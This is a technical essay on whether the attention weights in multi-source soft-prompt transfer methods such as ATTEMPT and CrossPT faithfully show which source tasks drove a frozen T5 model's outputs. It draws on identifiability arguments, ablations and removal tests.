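Attention weights are identifiable if only one set of weights could have produced the attention head's output. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) shows that the weights can move in *n* − *r* independent directions without changing the output, where *n* is the number of vectors being weighted and *r* is their rank, the size of the largest subset in which no vector is a linear combination of the others.

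Each attention head in T5-base uses value vectors of 64 numbers, so the matrix of these vectors has rank at most 64. For a text of 100 tokens, the attention weights can therefore change in at least 36 independent directions without changing the head's output, or 35 if they must still sum to one. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) proposes subtracting the part of the weights that doesn't affect the output and calls the rest effective attention. Its values can be negative, so they can't be read as shares. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes a different correction that keeps the weights positive and summing to one.

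ATTEMPT's weights don't appear to have this problem. The system mixes only seven prompts of 76,800 numbers each, so one of them is extremely unlikely to be an exact combination of the others. Anyone who knows the seven prompts and the blend can therefore work out the weights. The only exception is the very start of training, when the target prompt is a copy of the MNLI prompt (or the SQuAD prompt) and moving weight between the two copies doesn't change the blend.

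This defence assumes the seven prompts are fixed. But training sets the target prompt at the same time as the weights, so the system has another way to produce the same blend.

#### A counterexample

The following derivation is new, not taken from a published paper, and anyone can check it from the blend equation. Suppose the weights are the same for every input. The blend is

P_instance = (1 + aₜ₊₁)P_target + a₁P₁ + … + aₜPₜ.

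Now choose any other weights a₁′ to aₜ₊₁′ that are positive and sum to one, and replace the target prompt with

P_target′ = [(1 + aₜ₊₁)P_target + (a₁ − a₁′)P₁ + … + (aₜ − aₜ′)Pₜ] / (1 + aₜ₊₁′).

In the new blend, the coefficient 1 + aₜ₊₁′ cancels the denominator of the new target prompt. The target prompt's terms −a₁′P₁ to −aₜ′Pₜ then cancel the newly weighted source prompts, which leaves the original blend even though the weights have changed.

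For example, reduce each prompt to two numbers, with SST-2 = (2, 0) and QQP = (0, 1), and let the two systems differ in their Yelp prompts:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on SST-2 | 0.67 | 0.24 |
| Weight on QQP | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Weight on the Yelp prompt | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Yelp prompt | (1, 1) | (1.79, 0.61) |
| Blend | (2.43, 1.33) | (2.43, 1.33) |

T5 receives the same block of vectors from both systems, so its probabilities for any given review are the same with either one. But in a heat map of the attention weights, film reviews would appear to drive the output in System A, and paraphrases in System B.

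Wiegreffe and Pinter objected to Jain and Wallace's alternative weights because no trained module had been shown to produce them. ATTEMPT's module can produce the ones considered here. If the learned factor in its layer normalization is zero, the module outputs the learned offset for any input text. That offset has 768 numbers, enough to give seven pooled prompts any set of scores, as long as no pooled prompt is a linear combination of the others. Both systems are therefore possible settings of the same design.

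The derivation also applies to Pouramini and Faili's method, where the weights are constant within a target task. Their private prompt enters the blend once instead of twice, so aₜ₊₁ replaces 1 + aₜ₊₁ throughout.

#### Is either set of weights wrong?

A defender could say that each heat map correctly describes its own system. Deleting the SST-2 prompt removes 0.67 of it in System A and 0.24 in System B, so the prompt effects differ, perhaps in line with the weights. This is Wiegreffe and Pinter's argument that an explanation can be one of many, and it holds for the prompt effect.

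It doesn't work for a claim about which task's knowledge the model used. T5 does the same computation in both systems, which differ only in whether 0.43 of the SST-2 prompt is listed separately or included in the Yelp prompt. If the weights depend on how the prompts are divided, we can't use them to determine which film-review or paraphrase skills T5 drew on.

A possible repair, similar to effective attention, is to split the target prompt into a multiple bⱼ of each source prompt and a remainder at right angles to all of them. The total coefficient of source prompt j is then aⱼ + (1 + aₜ₊₁)bⱼ, which is the same for Systems A and B. These totals can be negative and need not sum to a fixed value, so they would make a less attractive heat map, but they would depend only on the source prompts and the blend that T5 receives.

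#### When the weights vary between inputs

ATTEMPT computes new weights for every input, and a single target prompt can't absorb every possible change in them. It can still absorb some. Suppose the module gives these weights to two kinds of Yelp review, with 0.03 on the Yelp prompt in both cases:

| Kind of review | SST-2, original | QQP, original | SST-2, altered | QQP, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
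| Reads like a film review | 0.70 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.67 |
| Complains about parking | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.10 | 0.87 |

The alteration moves 0.40 of the attention weight from SST-2 to QQP for every review. Adding 0.39 times the difference between the SST-2 and QQP prompts to the Yelp prompt compensates exactly, so the blends don't change. But the ranking of the two source prompts by weight reverses for both kinds of review.

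The SST-2 weight is still 0.20 higher for reviews that read like film reviews. Because the target prompt's weight is the same for both kinds of review, no change to the target prompt can compensate for that difference. So how a weight differs between inputs is more closely tied to the system's behaviour than its average is. The published heat map has one column per target task, so it shows the average weights but not how they differ between inputs.

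The argument is weaker here than for constant weights. ATTEMPT's attention module is small and might be unable to produce exactly the altered weights for thousands of different reviews. It would probably have to approximate them, so the outputs would be close rather than identical.

#### What training tends to find

System B is possible, but training might never lead to it. Training starts from a particular target prompt and attention module, and it might reach nearly the same weights every time. It also includes weight decay, a slight pressure towards small numbers, which favours some systems over others that behave identically. Asai and colleagues set its strength to 0.00001, so this preference is weak.

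They also report a variant in which each of the 100 rows of the blended prompt has its own set of weights. It performed about as well as the standard version, and better on some tasks. But the weights differed greatly between rows, and the target prompt got much more weight in the later ones. They suspect this is due to how T5 handles position. The result suggests that ordinary training can solve the tasks with quite different weights, although similar accuracy is a much looser standard than identical outputs.

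If repeated training runs did produce similar weights, a reader could trust that a heat map wasn't an accident of one run. But that consistency would not be evidence that the outputs depended on those weights, because training could reliably arrive at one of many sets of weights that give the same outputs.

### What a source prompt carries

A large weight on the SST-2 prompt shows that the model used what it learned about sentiment only if the prompt contains sentiment knowledge and little else.

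#### Prompts that look like something else

Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, tried to train prompts that did one task while looking like the instructions for another. They used GPT-2 with 774 million parameters and five classification datasets. Training rewarded right answers, as usual, and penalized the prompt's distance from the word vectors of a chosen text. They used 62 texts, about half of them instructions for unrelated tasks and the rest random sentences.

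| Dataset | Accuracy, ordinary prompt | Accuracy, disguised prompt | Match with the chosen text |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 92.4% | 91.9% | 98.1 |
| AG News | 88.1% | 87.3% | 97.4 |
| TREC (types of question) | 88.0% | 86.0% | 86.1 |

The last column compares the chosen text with the words nearest to the trained prompt, on a scale where 100 is a perfect match. The words nearest to one prompt for grading film reviews were a line of computer code, yet the prompt was about as accurate as an ordinary one. The average loss of accuracy was about the same whether the chosen text correctly described the task or was irrelevant to it. Keeping the prompt close to the chosen text reduced accuracy less in larger models, with a loss of 0.2% in the largest GPT-2 and 1.2% in the smallest.

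According to Khashabi and colleagues, this happens because infinitely many prompts have the same nearest words, and a deep model can respond very differently to small differences between those prompts. Their result makes looking up nearby words an unreliable way to check a prompt's contents. It doesn't show that ordinary prompts contain foreign knowledge, because the researchers deliberately pulled the disguised prompts towards the wrong text.

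If small differences can determine what a prompt does, blending it with six other prompts might change its function altogether. Each source prompt was trained on its own task, alone and at full strength. That training doesn't ensure that 67% of the SST-2 prompt, mixed with parts of other prompts, provides 67% of the skill, or any of it. The second stage of training can make the blend work, but it may do so by using the SST-2 prompt's numbers for something new.

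#### Descriptions drawn from prompts

The best evidence for the premise comes from Ramati, Gottesman and Geva (2025), in *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts*. They run a language model on a soft prompt and copy the vectors it computes at an intermediate layer. In a second run, they give the model a few descriptions of other tasks followed by placeholders, and replace the placeholders with the copied vectors. The model then continues the text with a description of its own.

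For a prompt trained on SST-2, one continuation was "Identify the sentiment of a text: positive or negative". Prompts for AG News produced lists of topics such as sports, business, world and technology. The best descriptions named every label in the task. The method worked better for more accurate prompts, as expected if the descriptions reflect what a prompt has learned. When the researchers removed the example descriptions or replaced them with nonsense, the model still named relevant labels, so it wasn't simply copying from the examples.

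So a good soft prompt can contain recognizable information about its task. But many of these descriptions are mostly the task's labels. A prompt that mainly makes a model answer "positive" or "negative" would produce the same description as one that contained detailed information about how reviewers express disappointment. Descriptions were also sometimes unclear, especially early in training, and the researchers left TREC out of the results because its prompts were neither accurate nor easy to interpret.

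A second experiment counts against "little else". Ramati and colleagues trained ten prompts on SNLI, an entailment dataset in which certain words are known shortcuts to certain labels. They then asked the model which features each prompt used for each label. The shortcut words appeared in the answers early in training. Prompts whose answers contained such a word tended to overpredict the matching label, while the others showed no such bias on average.

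MNLI is also an entailment dataset, and its source prompt may carry similar shortcuts. A large weight on it could then mean that ATTEMPT had reused a shortcut based on the word "not" rather than any ability to reason about entailment. Ramati and colleagues found only a correlation between the descriptions and the predictions, and they say a causal test remains to be done. Their experiments also used LLaMA models, not T5.

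#### What a prompt can add to a frozen model

A prompt might also contribute less than "knowledge" suggests. *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi) studies what learned vectors can do to a model with fixed parameters. Most of its results concern prefix-tuning, which adds learned vectors at every layer and is at least as powerful as a soft prompt.

Consider one attention head that gives three words weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If a learned vector joins them and receives a weight of 0.4, the words share the remaining 0.6 and get 0.30, 0.18 and 0.12. Their proportions haven't changed, because softmax computes each word's score without reference to the new vector. If t is the head's original output and v is what the head extracts from the learned vector, the new output is

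0.4v + 0.6t.

The learned vector can push the output in a fixed direction and shrink the rest, but within that layer it can't change which words the head attends to.

Petrov and colleagues tested the consequences on small transformers that process lists of digits:

| What the model already knew | What the new training was for | Accuracy after prefix-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting upwards | Sorting downwards | 0% |
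| Sorting upwards, sorting downwards, adding one, adding two | Any one of these four | 90–98% |
| The same four, in a deeper model | Sorting upwards and then adding one | 93% |
| The same four, in a deeper model | Counting how often each digit occurs | 1% |

Retraining all the parameters of the first model taught it to sort in descending order with 85% accuracy, so the task wasn't too hard for it. The second model's input didn't specify which of its four tasks to do, and the model got each one right about a quarter of the time until a prefix selected one. In these experiments a prefix could select or combine skills that the model already had, but it couldn't teach a new one.

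On this view, the SST-2 prompt may be more like a switch than a store of knowledge about film reviews. Training used the 67,000 reviews to find the switch, while the ability to recognize sentiment came from T5. The prompt effect could still be large, because turning on a switch can cause an output. But saying that SST-2 "drove" the answer would leave out T5's contribution.

The theory's limits are less strict for T5 than for these small models. A learned vector in one layer can change what later layers attend to. Prompt positions in T5 also attend to the text, so after the first layer the prompt's vectors depend on the input. Petrov and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments mostly use toy problems and leave open how far the limits apply to large models. A soft prompt of 76,800 numbers can presumably also hold some task-specific detail.

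### Other routes from a task to the output

In ATTEMPT, a source task can influence the output through at least three routes besides its own prompt, and the heat map shows none of them. A weight near zero therefore doesn't rule the task out, though it nearly would if the prompt were the only route.

#### The target prompt's starting point

The target prompt for RTE starts as a copy of the MNLI prompt. After training, it equals the MNLI prompt plus some change D, so the blend is

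(1 + a_target + a_MNLI)P_MNLI + (1 + a_target)D + the other weighted source prompts.

Suppose the module gives MNLI a weight of 0.05 and the target prompt a weight of 0.50. The heat map would show 0.05 for MNLI, but the coefficient of P_MNLI in this expression is 1.55. No other source prompt can have a coefficient above one.

Asai and colleagues attribute the low weight on MNLI to this starting point, and so concede that a task can have a low weight because it influences the model in another way. MNLI's weight could therefore be low for the same reason on Yelp, PAWS and every other target task that starts from MNLI.

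Training could leave little of the original MNLI prompt, since D might contain a large negative multiple of it. This seems plausible with enough training examples, and it may be what happens for Yelp, where starting from the most similar source prompt instead of random words raised accuracy only from 95.1% to 95.4%.

PAWS is a counterexample. It has 49,000 training examples, but prompt tuning got 55.8% right when it started from random words and 91.1% when it started from a source prompt, so the starting point still mattered long after training began. The software chose the source prompt by similarity in this comparison, so the benefit for PAWS didn't necessarily come from MNLI. But in ATTEMPT the PAWS prompt does start from the MNLI prompt, and the heat map doesn't show this, only a large weight on QQP. Comparing the released target prompts with the MNLI prompt would show how much of it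 survived, though even a small surviving part could have been essential for finding a good solution.

#### The attention module's earlier training

To pretrain the attention module, Asai and colleagues give each source task a second, temporary prompt and train these prompts together with the module. Training on the target task then starts from the module's two pretrained projections and its layer normalization.

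So SST-2 can affect a Yelp answer by changing how much weight the QQP prompt gets. Deleting the SST-2 prompt from the finished system wouldn't remove this influence, and the weight on SST-2 doesn't measure it. The effect may be small. Skipping the preliminary stage lowered BoolQ accuracy by only 0.03 points in the paper's ablation, although individual answers can change even when accuracy doesn't.

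In the multi-task version, target tasks also influence each other. Yelp, PAWS, WinoGrande and SciTail share one attention module, so training on a PAWS example can change the weights a Yelp review later receives. But the PAWS prompt isn't part of the blend for Yelp, so it has no weight there.

#### What T5 had already seen

The most important way a training task can influence the output is through the frozen model. In *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019) compared training T5 on unlabelled web text alone with training it on a mixture of web text and labelled tasks. Both worked about equally well after further training on each task, and the team used the mixture for the final models.

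The mixture consisted of the supervised tasks in the T5 paper, whose list of results for "every task we study" includes MNLI, QNLI, QQP, SST-2, SQuAD and ReCoRD. These are ATTEMPT's six source tasks, so T5 was trained on all of them. The list also includes nine of ATTEMPT's 17 target tasks, such as RTE and BoolQ, but not Yelp, PAWS, NewsQA, WinoGrande or SciTail.

T5-base saw the six source tasks often during training, with roughly three examples from them for every seven pieces of web text. When mixing the data, Raffel and colleagues treated the web text as if it contained 2.62 million examples and sampled from each labelled dataset in proportion to its size. The six tasks have about 1.12 million examples between them.

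SST-2 can therefore influence a Yelp label even if the SST-2 prompt has no weight. T5 learned to label film reviews before anyone trained a soft prompt, and the Yelp target prompt might select that skill on its own. Ordinary prompt tuning did well on Yelp without any source prompts, but it used a model already trained on SST-2. Removing SST-2 from both stages of ATTEMPT's training would not remove it from T5's, so the comparison would measure only the effect of training on SST-2 a second time.

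Raffel and colleagues provide some evidence that a model hardly needs to have seen a task before if all of its parameters are then trained on that task. They left one task at a time out of the mixture and then trained the full model on the missing task. Compared with the full mixture, the average GLUE score fell from 83.1 to 82.0, while the SuperGLUE score rose from 71.0 to 71.7. But the model could make up for the missing task by changing its parameters. A soft prompt can't change them, and if Petrov and colleagues are right, it depends on skills the model already has.

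Google later released T5 v1.1, which the documentation for T5X, Google's software for training such models, describes as "Pre-trained on C4 only without mixing in the downstream tasks". (C4 is the collection of web text.) According to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, v1.1, unlike the original T5, needs further training before it can be used for a task. Using a model like this would rule out influence from the labelled data in the original T5's training.

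Asai and colleagues tried an adapted version of v1.1 but couldn't reproduce the published results for prompt tuning, even after searching through five learning rates and five batch sizes, so they went back to the original T5. Their failure would be expected if soft prompts rely on tasks the model has already learned. However, v1.1 also differs from the original in its internal functions and in other details of its training. Lester and colleagues had also made prompt tuning work on the adapted version, so the difficulty may have been with the settings.

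Earlier training on a task doesn't guarantee that a prompt can make use of it, either. T5 had already been trained on RTE, yet ordinary prompt tuning did hardly better than guessing on it. A source prompt might make an existing skill accessible. If so, an answer on Yelp could depend both on the SST-2 prompt and on what T5 had already learned from the same film reviews, and removing either might change the answer. The prompt's weight doesn't show how much each contributed.

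## What existing experiments show

Most experiments on blended prompts measure accuracy, but a system can be accurate even if its attention weights don't show which training tasks drove its output. Testing the strong claim requires comparing a prompt's weight with how the output changes when that prompt is removed. Asai and colleagues didn't make that comparison, but they measured how well ATTEMPT works with some of its parts missing.

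### ATTEMPT with parts missing

One experiment compared the full single-task system with four reduced versions on BoolQ, NewsQA and WinoGrande. Each version appears to have been trained separately. To save time, only 10,000 training examples were used for NewsQA. Scores are F1 for NewsQA and accuracy for the other two datasets.

| Version | BoolQ | NewsQA | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 77.06 | 61.84 | 57.61 |
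| No earlier training of the attention module on source tasks | 77.03 | 60.95 | 57.22 |
| One source prompt | 76.25 | 60.92 | 55.56 |
| Equal, constant weights on the source prompts | 73.57 | 52.55 | 56.03 |
| No target prompt | 50.89 | 55.26 | 47.89 |

Leaving out the target prompt lowered accuracy most on BoolQ and WinoGrande, to about the level of random guessing. That fits the target prompt's large share of the blend. However, the target prompt was absent during training, so the model could only learn new ways to mix six fixed prompts, and the low scores show that such mixtures aren't enough for these tasks. The experiment didn't test the effect of removing the target prompt from a trained model.

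Replacing learned attention with constant weights lowered scores by 3.5 points on BoolQ, 9.3 on NewsQA and 1.6 on WinoGrande. Asai and colleagues conclude that learned attention is important, which seems right for accuracy. But the constant version can't favour one source prompt over another, reduce the total amount of source prompt in the blend, or vary the blend between inputs. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of these three limits.

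On NewsQA, constant weights did much worse than a single source prompt. Perhaps the sentiment and paraphrase prompts interfered with the reading task, and constant weights couldn't reduce their influence. If so, the learned weights helped mainly by suppressing unhelpful prompts, which is not enough to show which prompt produced an answer.

The target prompt could in principle have cancelled the unhelpful prompts, because constant weights add the same block of numbers to the blend for every input, and the target prompt can absorb any constant change. The constant version can therefore produce exactly the same prompts as ordinary prompt tuning, but it scored 73.57 on BoolQ, while ordinary prompt tuning scored 61.71. The difference of almost 12 points must come from where training started and how it proceeded. So source prompts can improve a system a great deal by making training easier, and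 the weights in the finished system don't show this effect.

Replacing six source prompts with one lowered scores by less than a point on BoolQ and NewsQA and by about two points on WinoGrande. Including any one of the missing prompts in training therefore probably has little effect on accuracy, whatever its weight was in the full system. Individual answers may still have changed, some from right to wrong and others from wrong to right.

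In the first version of the paper, the run without the attention module's earlier training scored 0.89 points lower on NewsQA, nearly as large a drop as from leaving out five source prompts (0.92). In the multi-task version, skipping that training did not lower the score on BoolQ, but lowered it by 0.14 points on NewsQA and 1.59 on WinoGrande. Source tasks can thus contribute about as much by shaping the module as by adding their prompts to the blend, at least on some tasks. The differences are small, though, and the paper gives one score per version with no range across runs, so some of them may be due to chance.

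The ablations show that learned attention weights improve accuracy, but none of them removes an individual source prompt from a trained system. Their results would be the same whether or not the prompt with the largest weight was the most influential.

### Adding source prompts

In another test in the same paper, Asai and colleagues did vary named source tasks, giving ATTEMPT a few source prompts and adding the others step by step. Adding the SQuAD and ReCoRD prompts improved performance on BoolQ but lowered it on RTE.

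The gain on BoolQ makes sense, because all three datasets ask about a passage of text. The loss on RTE bears more on the strong claim. Softmax gives every prompt a positive weight, so a heat map for RTE would show SQuAD and ReCoRD as contributors, although accuracy was better without them. The attention module could have limited the harm by giving those two prompts tiny weights, but apparently it didn't make them small enough, which suggests that training doesn't always match a prompt's weight to its usefulness.

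I would not lean hard on the size of the RTE result.

The RTE scores in the paper's main results are all consistent with a test set of 139 items. Each item is then worth about 0.7 points, so a few answers could produce a visible drop. The order in which prompts are added also matters, because a prompt that helps when added second may add nothing when added fifth. Adding six prompts in one order tests at most seven of the 64 possible combinations.

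The multi-task results measure how much target tasks influence each other, which the attention weights do not show. When RTE shared its attention module with other target tasks, its accuracy rose from 73.38% to 76.97%, or five more correct answers out of 139.

The variant with separate weights for each row of the prompt gives 100 very different weights to SST-2 instead of one, and their average might describe hardly any of the rows.

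### Scoring prompts in isolation

Pouramini and Faili (2024) ran a more direct test in *Enhancing Few-Shot Transfer Learning with Optimized Multi-Task Prompt Tuning*, which preceded their work on CrossPT. They trained T5-base on eight GLUE tasks together, with up to 32 examples per task in the main experiments. The tasks share a few source prompts, and each also has a private prompt, which plays the role of ATTEMPT's target prompt. The weights are fixed for each task.

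The source prompts start from random numbers, and every task adjusts them during training, so they have no task labels. A large weight on a source prompt wouldn't identify a training task, even if the weight perfectly predicted that prompt's effect.

The researchers tested what each prompt contributed by masking all the others and running the trained model on about 100 test items. The table shows the MNLI results for the version that adds the source and private prompts together.

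| Prompts kept | Answers the model gave | Right answers out of 99 |
|---|---|---|
| Source only | 92 "entailment", 6 "not-entailment", 1 "contradiction" | 30 |
| Private only | 92 "contradiction", 7 "neutral" | 34 |
| Both | 61 "neutral", 24 "contradiction", 14 "entailment" | 61 |

With either prompt alone, the model did about as well as guessing among three labels, but with both it got nearly twice as many right. Its most common answer with both prompts was "neutral", which it never gave with the source prompt alone and gave only seven times with the private prompt alone. The prompts may push in opposite directions and largely cancel out, so that the answer depends mostly on the text. Either way, dividing the credit for a "neutral" answer between the prompts makes little sense, because the answer depended on the combination.

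The QQP results show how much the definition of "output" matters. With only the source prompt, the model answered "not-entailment" for 84 of 99 question pairs. That label belongs to other tasks, so all 84 answers counted as wrong, although 54 of the pairs were not duplicates. By the counts in the paper, the source prompt alone got 8 pairs right (the printed accuracy of 0.8 seems to be a misprint for 0.08), and both prompts together got 86. The source prompt may have carried a useful distinction that the private prompt converted into QQP's labels.

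Masking all but one prompt also raises the validity problem, because it creates a blend that did not occur in training. In a version that multiplies the private prompt by the source prompts instead of adding them, removing either part gave a score of zero. These scores probably result from multiplying a prompt by zero, and they don't show which part mattered more.

#### Reliance and benefit

Pouramini and Faili say that the tasks relying mainly on their private prompts, SST-2 and CoLA (a test of whether a sentence is grammatical), also benefit least from training with other tasks. Their accuracy figures only partly support this. The next table shows the isolation results, from models trained on 16 examples per task, beside the scores at that training size. In STS-B, the model rates how similar two sentences are.

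| Task | Prompts it mainly relied on | Ordinary prompt tuning | Shared source prompts added |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Private | 89.4 | 88.3 |
| CoLA | Private | 34.1 | 68.3 |
| STS-B | Source | 84.4 | 85.8 |
| QNLI | Source | 60.3 | 82.1 |
| MNLI | Both | 28.7 | 72.5 |

The results for SST-2 and QNLI are as expected, but those for STS-B are not. On STS-B, the finished system relied on the source prompts, yet ordinary prompt tuning did nearly as well without any. This looks like the Yelp case described earlier, where the trained system depends on a prompt but could have been trained to perform well without it.

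CoLA showed the reverse pattern. The model relied on CoLA's private prompt, but the CoLA score doubled when it was trained with other tasks. Those tasks may have improved the private prompt during training, an effect that the weights on the source prompts wouldn't show. A simpler explanation is that ordinary prompt tuning failed with so few examples. With 32 examples, the two methods scored 71.5 and 71.6 on CoLA. The methods also differ in ways other than prompt sharing, so the table is only a rough guide to training effects. Still, it gives reason to measure the prompt effect and the training effect separately.

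#### Weights beside isolated scores

For a second group of six tasks, Pouramini and Faili showed the learned weights alongside the scores that two source prompts each got on their own. The two prompts scored about the same on each task when the weights were constant, but they specialized when the weights were learned, and the paraphrase tasks (MRPC and PAWS) separated from the sentiment tasks (Yelp and IMDb). The researchers take this as a sign that the weights help keep conflicting tasks apart.

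This is evidence for a link between weights and effects, and it comes from intervening on a trained model, but it is limited. It covers only 12 pairs of task and source prompt, and the researchers report no correlation between weight and score. An isolated score measures what a prompt can do alone, while the prompt effect depends on what the rest of the blend can do without it. The evidence also concerns whole tasks, so it can't show whether the weights explain any single answer.

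The same paper gives a reason to distrust weights learned from very little data. Constant weights did better than learned ones when examples were scarce, but learned weights became the better choice as the number of examples grew. The researchers suggest that a few examples may not be enough to adjust the weights properly.

How much the model relied on the source prompts rather than the private prompts also depended on the private prompts' learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves them. On RTE, for instance, the model relied more on the source prompts when the private prompt's learning rate was low. Which prompts a model relies on may therefore partly reflect a setting its designer chose.

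Finally, the researchers added MNLI to the second group of tasks, and average performance improved. This comes close to measuring the effect of training on a task, but it is an easy case. The group already contained MultiNLI, which is the same dataset under its full name, so adding MNLI mostly supplied more examples of an existing task.

### CrossPT and its heat maps

In CrossPT, Pouramini and Faili compared more ways of combining source and private prompts. The table gives average scores on the eight GLUE tasks and on a second group of seven.

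| Prompts used | GLUE, 16 examples | GLUE, 32 examples | Second group, 32 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several source prompts learned from scratch, plus private | 71.98 | 76.11 | 68.30 |
| Pre-trained source prompts, trained further, plus private | 71.65 | 73.71 | 68.35 |
| Pre-trained source prompts, trained further, no private | 70.81 | 73.17 | 62.64 |
| Pre-trained source prompts, frozen, plus private | 62.38 | 71.36 | 65.37 |
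| Private only | 56.37 | 69.40 | 59.19 |
| One source prompt shared by all tasks, no private | 59.67 | 53.59 | 62.92 |

In the last row, the shared source prompt is the only candidate, so softmax gives it a weight of 1 on every task, whether it helps or not. This design had the lowest average on GLUE with 32 examples, but its scores there varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 18.74, and it wasn't the worst in the other two columns. A maximal weight can therefore go with poor performance, though a design with only one candidate is hardly a fair test of attention.

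The frozen version is the most similar to ATTEMPT, and its labels are the easiest to interpret because the SST-2 prompt doesn't change after training on SST-2. Training the source prompts further raised the GLUE average by 9.3 points with 16 examples and 2.4 with 32. But every task can then change every source prompt, so a prompt labelled "SST-2" may also encode much from training on QQP or MNLI. Some of the accuracy gain therefore comes from training that makes the labels less reliable.

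The heat maps for the versions without private prompts show attention concentrated on a few relevant source prompts, with entailment tasks forming one cluster and paraphrase tasks and STS-B another. This supports the weak claim. When the researchers added private prompts, much of the attention weight for difficult tasks shifted to them. Yet with pre-trained source prompts and 32 examples, the GLUE average was almost the same with private prompts (73.71) as without them (73.17). As in ATTEMPT's row-by-row variant, models with quite different weight patterns had similar accuracy.

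Pouramini and Faili also put a second heat map beside the weights, showing the cosine similarity between each task's blended prompt and the source prompts (1 for vectors pointing the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles). Each blended prompt is made from the source prompts, so much of the agreement between the two maps is expected and doesn't independently confirm the weights.

If two source prompts are vectors of equal length at right angles to each other, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, their blend is √(0.81 + 0.01), or about 0.91, times as long as either prompt. Its cosine similarity is 0.9/0.91, or 0.99, to the first prompt and 0.1/0.91, or 0.11, to the second. These figures can be calculated from the weights alone, without running the language model. The same is true of the paper's summary score, which multiplies weights by similarities and averages the result over tasks. The score describes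 how blends are made but doesn't measure how T5 responds to them.

### Four maps of the same tasks

If prompt weights measured how related two tasks are, different methods should give roughly the same weights. *Learning Optimal Prompt Ensemble for Multi-source Visual Prompt Transfer* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) compares four methods on 13 image tasks, such as recognizing flowers, counting objects and judging distances. All four methods place soft prompts before the pieces of an image and feed both to the same frozen vision model.

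The maps of weights differed between methods. The researchers' own method, HGPrompt, gave large weights to pairs of related tasks, such as finding an object's location and finding its orientation. SPoT's map had no apparent structure. ATTEMPT and another method, PANDA, put weight on only a few pairs.

| Method | Average accuracy on 13 tasks |
|---|---|
| HGPrompt | 59.6% |
| PANDA | 58.7% |
| SPoT | 58.5% |
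| ATTEMPT | 56.9% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that only HGPrompt captures the relations between the tasks. Their main evidence is that its map matches what a person would expect, which makes it plausible. Higher accuracy doesn't show that a map is right, since SPoT was more accurate than ATTEMPT even though its map had no visible pattern. The four maps disagree, so the weights can't all measure relatedness well, and someone who saw only one map couldn't detect the disagreement.

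HGPrompt's weights are also less directly connected to the output than ATTEMPT's. The method runs the vision model once with each source prompt, blends the resulting features, and chooses weights that make the blended features differ as much as possible between classes of image. It also favours weights under which training would adjust the prompts in similar ways. It then uses those weights to blend the prompts themselves. But the model isn't linear, so a blended prompt may not produce the blended features. Further training on the target task also changes the blended prompt, so the weights describe the initial prompt rather than the one used to classify images.

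As with ATTEMPT, learned weights improved accuracy. On eight of the datasets, a plain average of the source prompts scored 64.4%. Choosing weights only to separate the classes gave 66.7%, choosing them only to make the training adjustments agree gave 66.4%, and doing both gave 67.6%. Two quite different criteria therefore produced almost the same gain, which further suggests that weights can be useful without identifying which training tasks drove the output.

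### Attention tested by removal in other systems

Systems can also use attention to blend components other than prompts. AdapterFusion, for example, first trains adapters on separate tasks and then learns how to combine them for each new task. As with prompts, the question is whether the weight on a task's adapter shows how much that task drove the output. Researchers have directly tested such weights in systems that do quite different jobs.

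Won (2026), in *When and why do handcrafted cues help self-supervised anti-spoofing?*, tested a fake-voice detector that has to catch both synthetic speech and replayed recordings of a real speaker. The detector runs the audio through a frozen speech model, takes one vector from each of 13 layers, and blends the vectors using attention. The attention weights are determined by 152 hand-designed acoustic measurements. As in ATTEMPT, a small trained module weights vectors from a frozen source, and another network processes the blend.

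Won removed one layer at a time from the attention path and measured how much the detector's error rate rose. If the attention weights are faithful, removing the layers with the largest weights should increase the error rate the most.

| | Replayed recordings | Synthetic speech |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation between a layer's weight and the damage from removing it | 0.62 (p = 0.03) | −0.28 (p = 0.35) |
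| Error rate of the full detector | 2.00% | 2.19% |
| Error rate without the whole hand-designed branch | 2.76% | 1.52% |

The attention weights were a fair guide to which layers mattered for replayed recordings, but there was no sign that they were for synthetic speech. Both results came from the same trained model with the same attention module. Finding that the weights are faithful on one target task is therefore weak evidence that they are faithful on another, even in the multi-task version of ATTEMPT, where several tasks share a module.

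Erratic weights didn't cause the failure. When Won repeatedly resampled the test recordings, the average maps had a rank correlation of 0.99 with each other, and the largest weight was always in the same position. So a stable heat map can still be a poor explanation. But this test varied only the recordings and used a single trained model, so it doesn't show that a second training run would give the same map.

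The last two rows come from a separate test, in which Won removed the contribution of the acoustic measurements and of everything that attention had selected using them. This made the detector worse at catching replays but better at catching synthetic speech. Won concludes that attention is faithful where the branch that uses it helps detection. This hypothesis is sensible and fits the earlier finding that attention over words explains more on tasks that need attention, but it rests on only two cases.

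The correlations are uncertain. With only 13 layers, a correlation of 0.62 is compatible with true values from roughly 0.1 to 0.9. Won also points out that neighbouring layers overlap, so one can compensate when another is removed, and that the test on synthetic speech may have been too insensitive to detect a real relationship.

Two features of the design add to this. First, the detector also receives a plain average of all 13 layers, which the removals left intact, so information from a "removed" layer could still reach the decision without passing through attention. MNLI has a similar second route in ATTEMPT, through the starting point of the target prompt. Second, Won removed a layer by setting its vectors to zero before the softmax. A zero vector still gets a positive weight, so the removal also shrank the blend, which Serrano and Smith had avoided by rescaling the other weights.

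Results are more favourable for the forecasting model in *CVTA* (Joshi and Hauskrecht, 2026), which uses attention to blend information about different variables, such as a hospital patient's heart rate and potassium level, and predict the next measurements. The researchers report that erasure tests support the faithfulness of its attention weights. These tests mask the variables with the largest weights and check whether the forecasts get worse. A convincing test also has to show that masking other variables does less harm, since removing almost any useful information can raise the error.

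Two features of this model should help attention do well. Each variable has its own vector, which hasn't mixed with the others before attention weights it, and only a small network separates the blend from the forecast. In ATTEMPT, the blend has to pass through all of T5.

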